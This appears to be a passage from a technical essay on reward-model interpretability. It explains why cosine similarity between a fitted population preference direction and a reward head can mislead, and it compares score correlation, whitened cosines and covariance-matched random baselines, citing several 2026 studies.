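h is the answer's last-token activation, V is a matrix with a few columns (eight in the main fits), w̄ is a list of weights that all users share, and a_u is user u's deviation from w̄. V, w̄ and a_u were fitted together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all users' pairs, with penalties on the lengths of Vw̄ and Va_u. The population direction is p = Vw̄. Like the reward head, it is a single vector with 4,096 coordinates, and p·h is a score.

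The individual deviations did not help on real data. Setting them all to zero changed accuracy on held-out Community Alignment pairs by less than 0.1 points, although the method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in synthetic data. The population direction p ranked 63.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly on PRISM and 70.5 percent on Community Alignment, compared with 59.0 and 63.6 percent for Skywork's own head. It also beat the difference in means and the logistic regression direction. Since p is also a single direction, its lead over logistic regression probably comes from details of the fitting, such as the tuned penalty.

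### Low cosines, similar scores

The score correlation r between directions u and v is the correlation between u·δ_i and v·δ_i across the held-out pairs. The table shows r next to the cosine between u and v. The last column estimates the fraction of pairs that both directions rank the same way, using the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which holds for normally distributed scores centred on zero.

| Directions compared | Cosine | Score correlation | Same ranking (%) |
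|---|---|---|---|
| p and the reward head, PRISM | 0.012 | 0.630 | 72 |
| p and the reward head, Community Alignment | 0.055 | 0.749 | 77 |
| p from two separate halves of the users | 0.372 | 0.924 | 88 |
| p from PRISM and p from Community Alignment | 0.033 | 0.610 | 71 |

On PRISM, the cosine between p and the reward head is 0.012, less than one standard deviation from zero under the random-direction baseline. p is therefore no closer to the reward head than a random vector would be, but their scores clearly agree.

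The third row comes from 941 Community Alignment users, whom Eldagla and colleagues split into halves. The direction from the first half ranked 67.0 percent of the second half's held-out pairs correctly, almost as many as the second half's own direction (67.2 percent). When they stopped ten fits early, the directions also differed from one another, with cosines as low as 0.68, but were only 0.2 points less accurate than the finished fits.

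Two directions with highly correlated scores are not necessarily interchangeable. The direction fitted to PRISM had a score correlation of 0.61 with the direction fitted to Community Alignment, but it was only 59.8 percent accurate on Community Alignment pairs, worse than the reward head.

### Why scores can agree when vectors do not

Let C be the covariance matrix of the differences δ. The covariance between the scores u·δ and v·δ is u·Cv, and their variances are u·Cu and v·Cv, so

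score correlation = u·Cv / (√(u·Cu) √(v·Cv)).

The score correlation is a cosine weighted by C. If we choose axes along which the differences are uncorrelated, with variance s_k² along axis k, its numerator is the sum of s_k² u_k v_k, whereas the ordinary dot product is the sum of u_k v_k. An axis along which answers barely differ therefore has little effect on the score correlation, even though the ordinary cosine counts it fully. Because the head and p are both readouts, changing coordinates does not change their score correlation.

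In two dimensions, the directions u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) have a cosine of zero. Suppose four answer pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so that answers vary twice as much along the first axis as along the second. Then u gives the scores 3, 1, −1 and −3, and v gives 1, 3, −3 and −1. The covariance is 3 and both variances are 5, so the scores have a correlation of 0.6. The two scores have the same sign for every pair, so both directions score the same answer higher in all four.

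A high cosine can be just as misleading. The directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of −0.6 if the two coordinates are uncorrelated across answers and the first has 20 times the standard deviation of the second.

Another experiment by Eldagla and colleagues shows how uneven the variation is in Skywork. They removed the component of p along the reward head. On Community Alignment this shortened p by only 0.15 percent, but the correlation between its scores and the head's fell from 0.749 to 0.078. Given these numbers, the formula implies that answers differ about 19 times as much along the head as along the rest of p. The same calculation for PRISM, where the correlation fell only from 0.630 to 0.553, gives a factor of about 10.

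Eldagla and colleagues conclude from the removal that p's advantage over the head does not come from the head's own direction. This fits PRISM, where accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but on Community Alignment it fell by 4.2 points, more than half of p's lead over the head. They also report that p and the head share only one or two of their top 50 sparse autoencoder features. But they found those features by projecting each vector onto the autoencoder's dictionary, which relies on raw geometry as the cosine does.

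Much of p barely affects its scores because of how p is fitted. The loss depends only on scores, so it only weakly constrains p's coordinates along axes with low variance. With n training pairs, the noise in the average difference along axis k is about s_k/√n. Logistic regression with a weak penalty divides this by roughly s_k², which leaves noise of 1/(s_k√n), largest where answers vary least. Two groups of users can therefore produce quite different vectors with nearly the same scores. A difference in means doesn't involve this division, so its noise is smallest along those axes. This is probably why the difference in means has a cosine of 0.43 to 0.45 with the head, while p, which predicts people's choices better, has a cosine close to zero.

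Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested the same formula on probes that detect false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained each probe on one kind of text and tested it on others. The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of probes, including a pair with almost perfect transfer, from statements true by definition to empirical facts (AUC 0.99), and a pair with poor transfer, from sycophantic lies to definitions (0.60). Some of the close fit follows from how the covariance-weighted cosine is defined, because two probes whose scores agree on the test texts must perform about equally well there.

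### How uneven reward-model activations are

In the Llama-based reward model from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the average activation of the 799 harmful answers is almost as long (144.4) as a typical individual activation (146.4). If the activations pointed evenly in all directions, their average would have a length of about 5. The harmful answers' activations are therefore nearly parallel to each other, and so are the sound answers' activations. The activations of harmful and sound answers to the same prompt are only 27.6 degrees apart.

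The differences between paired answers are spread unevenly across directions. A typical harmful answer lies about 24 units from the harmful average, and a typical sound answer about 21 from the sound average, while the two answers in a pair are about 70 apart. Unless the two answers to a prompt tend to stray from their averages in opposite directions, nearly four fifths of the squared length of a typical difference lies along the average difference. An even spread over 4,096 dimensions would put 0.02 percent there. Near-parallel activations alone would not prove this unevenness, because the part that all answers share cancels when we subtract one answer from another. These pairs were written to differ in harmfulness, so the differences in more varied pairs would be less concentrated in one direction.

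Activations are uneven in other language models too. Ying and colleagues estimate that they have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for one model, raw cosines between safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across data splits. The paper does not interpret these cosines because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them.

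### Why evenly random directions are a weak baseline

The random-direction baseline of 1/√d is common. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives it and sets the significance threshold at three standard deviations. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses two standard deviations, although random pairs of text activations in one of its models have an average cosine of about 0.75.

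Directions extracted from text are not spread evenly. If two unrelated directions both follow the covariance C, the standard deviation of their cosine is about 1/√k, where

k = (s_1² + s_2² + …)² / (s_1⁴ + s_2⁴ + …)

is an effective number of dimensions. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if all the variation is along one axis. With k = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.016.

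Eldagla and colleagues compared their eleven concepts with p, and seven passed the test against the even baseline. The absolute cosines of those seven ranged from 0.035 for factuality to 0.077 for confidence. If k were 100, all seven would be less than one standard deviation from zero. k would have to be at least 680 for confidence to reach two standard deviations, and about 3,200 for factuality.

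This calculation may be too strict for p, because a fitted readout can lie mostly along axes with low variance, where random text differences have small components. For a fixed p of length 1, the right standard deviation is the spread of the scores p·δ divided by the typical length of δ, and anyone with the stored activations can compute both. Eldagla and colleagues also flipped each preference label with probability one half and refitted p. None of the eleven concepts passed with the new direction, so noise in the preference labels does not easily produce such cosines. But this test used only real concept directions, so it can't show whether a direction from arbitrary text unrelated to confidence would also have passed.

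The cosines may also understate how strongly p responds to a concept, because components that barely affect its scores still add to its length. The figures above imply that, on Community Alignment pairs, the head's scores vary about 13 times as much as p's when both vectors have length 1. Relative to how much each vector's scores vary, a cosine of 0.077 with p would be a larger effect than the head's 0.252. This comparison is rough because the concept cosines come from a separate fit, but it suggests that p might favour confident answers more strongly than the head does.

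### Baselines drawn from real text

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) considers an excess over an evenly random baseline weak evidence by itself, and uses random data with the same covariance as its main comparison. For reward models, such a baseline takes a few lines of code:

1. Take the stored differences δ_i from a large set of ordinary preference pairs.
2. Give each a random weight g_i from a normal distribution, and add up the products g_i δ_i.
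3. Scale the sum to length 1 and compute its cosine with the reward head.
4. Repeat a thousand times, and compare the concept's cosine with the results.

The sums have the same covariance as the stored differences, so there is no need to compute a matrix with millions of entries. Subtracting the average difference first keeps the preference signal out of the baseline.

The other option is to shuffle the labels by swapping the positive and negative answers in a random half of the pairs, then extract a direction again by the same method. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared this with other baselines for a difference-in-means direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It drew 320 directions of each kind and measured their cosines with the real direction.

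| How the random directions were drawn | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly in all dimensions | 0.014 | 0 |
| Evenly within the eight directions of largest variation | 0.338 | 7.8 |
| From the same 128 pairs with signs flipped at random | 0.577 | 25.3 |

If a direction is drawn uniformly at random from an eight-dimensional space, its cosine with any fixed vector in that space has a standard deviation of 0.354. The measured 0.338 therefore implies that the real direction lies almost entirely within eight of the model's several thousand dimensions.

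The real direction steered the model more strongly than all 320 evenly random ones. Four of the 320 sign-flipped directions had a larger effect, but their cosines with the real direction were between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were largely copies of it. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of these cosines is roughly

√(average of (v·δ_i)²) / √(average of |δ_i|²),

which does not shrink as the number of pairs grows. Shuffling makes the average difference much shorter, but scaling it back to length 1 hides this.

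A label-shuffling test of whether a reward model favours one side of the pairs should compare average margins, not cosines. For the 799 pairs of harmful and sound answers, the shuffled average margin would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the real value of −37.06 is 27 standard deviations from zero, which is overwhelming evidence. The shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of 0.57, so the real cosine, between −0.5 and −0.6, is only about one standard deviation from zero and gives almost no evidence.

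Shuffled cosines test whether a direction aligns with the reward head more than other directions from similar text do. For this test, the differences should come from ordinary preference pairs, because otherwise the concept's own direction dominates the baseline, as it did in Qwen3-14B.

### The whitened cosine

Another approach is to correct the cosine itself. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which studies bias in word embeddings, argues that the ordinary cosine is reliable only if the covariance is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix. Whitening meets this condition by replacing each activation h with C^(−1/2) h, where C is the activation covariance, so that activations vary equally in all directions.

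Activation differences and readouts change in opposite ways under whitening, so the whitened cosine has two forms. For activation differences a and b it is

a·C⁻¹b / (√(a·C⁻¹a) √(b·C⁻¹b)),

and for readouts u and v it is

u·Cv / (√(u·Cu) √(v·Cv)),

which is the score correlation again. Using the wrong form can reverse the answer. In the two-dimensional example, C has the variances 4 and 1, and the readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a whitened cosine of 0.6. If the same two vectors are activation differences, their whitened cosine is −0.6.

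The form with C applies when researchers use a difference in means to score answers. If they instead want to know whether two properties change the activations in similar ways, relative to how much activations normally vary, the form with C⁻¹ applies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the form with C to compare attention heads. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, because a network may barely use some directions.

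Between a concept direction and the reward head, the whitened alignment has a useful interpretation. If C comes from the concept pairs themselves, it equals

(m̄ / standard deviation of the margins) / √(δ̄·C⁻¹δ̄).

The numerator measures how well the head separates the two sides of the pairs, in standard deviations. The denominator is the best separation any linear readout could achieve on those pairs. A whitened alignment of 1 would mean the head is the best possible linear detector of the concept. The numerator requires only scores (its absolute value is 2.8 for the harmful and sound answers), but the denominator requires the inverse of C.

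### What whitening costs

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used the inverse form to study why training on harmless reasoning data made two Qwen2.5 models less safe. They computed a reasoning direction as the difference in mean activations between correct and incorrect solutions, and a safety direction as the difference between refusals and harmful answers. The whitened cosine between the two was negative from the 11th layer onward in the 3-billion-parameter model and from the 5th layer onward in the 7-billion-parameter model, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. They concluded that better reasoning moves activations slightly away from safety. In the layers they had identified as important for safety, training moved the larger model's activations away from safety, while the smaller model's activations shifted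 both toward and away from it, and these shifts nearly cancelled out.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from only 600 prompts, while the activations had 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions. Such a matrix has at most 599 directions with any variance, so at least 1,449 dimensions of the smaller model had none and the matrix had no inverse. They fixed this by adding 0.001 to the variance in every direction (ridge regularisation). The inverse then gives a weight of 1,000 to every direction in which the prompts did not vary. By their figures, the largest and smallest weights can differ by a factor of up to 400,000. The cosines could therefore depend heavily on directions about which the prompts provided no information.

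The amount added affects the result. A very large value turns the whitened cosine back into the ordinary one, and a very small value makes the least certain directions dominate. Repeating the calculation with several values would show whether a negative sign depends on the amount added. Using more texts also makes the variance estimates more precise. Eldagla and colleagues stored more than 30,000 activations for PRISM and 48,000 for Community Alignment, enough to estimate variances in all 4,096 dimensions, although the smallest would still be imprecise.

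Whitening magnifies whatever varies least, which would be a problem even with a perfect estimate of C. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the flattest direction about 50 times as much as the steepest. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect on embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Before whitening, the 95 directions of largest variation carried 66 percent of the squared length of an image embedding. Afterwards they carried 12 percent, which is their share of the 768 dimensions. The remaining 88 percent came from the 673 directions in which the original embeddings varied least.

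Those small directions carry some signal. Across two image models, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that these directions accounted for nearly all of the whitened length's ability to detect images unlike the reference set. Ying and colleagues likewise found that true and false statements were intermixed along the directions of largest variation, so keeping only those directions would have removed the distinction they were looking for. Whether whitening improves a comparison of activation differences therefore depends on where the concept lies, which can't be assumed in advance.

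The readout form avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require computing an inverse. It needs only the two directions' scores on the same held-out pairs, and a thousand pairs are enough to estimate the correlation to within a few hundredths. It is the better choice for comparing p with the reward head, or two fitted reward directions with each other.

| Question | Measure | What to report |
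|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model favour one side of the pairs? | Average reward margin | Number and source of the pairs, standard error |
| How much of the average difference lies along the head? | Reward alignment | Layer, treatment of the final normalisation, number of pairs, length of the average difference |
| Is an alignment larger than that of other directions from similar text? | Cosine compared with directions drawn from the activation covariance | Source of the differences, number of draws, standard deviation of the baseline |
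| Do two directions score answers alike? | Score correlation on held-out pairs | Dataset, number of pairs, accuracy of each direction |
| Is a fitted direction reproducible? | Score correlation between fits to separate groups of users | How the groups were split, and the ordinary cosine as well |
| Do two properties change the activations in similar ways? | Whitened cosine with the inverse covariance | Texts used for the covariance, their number, results for several strengths of regularisation |
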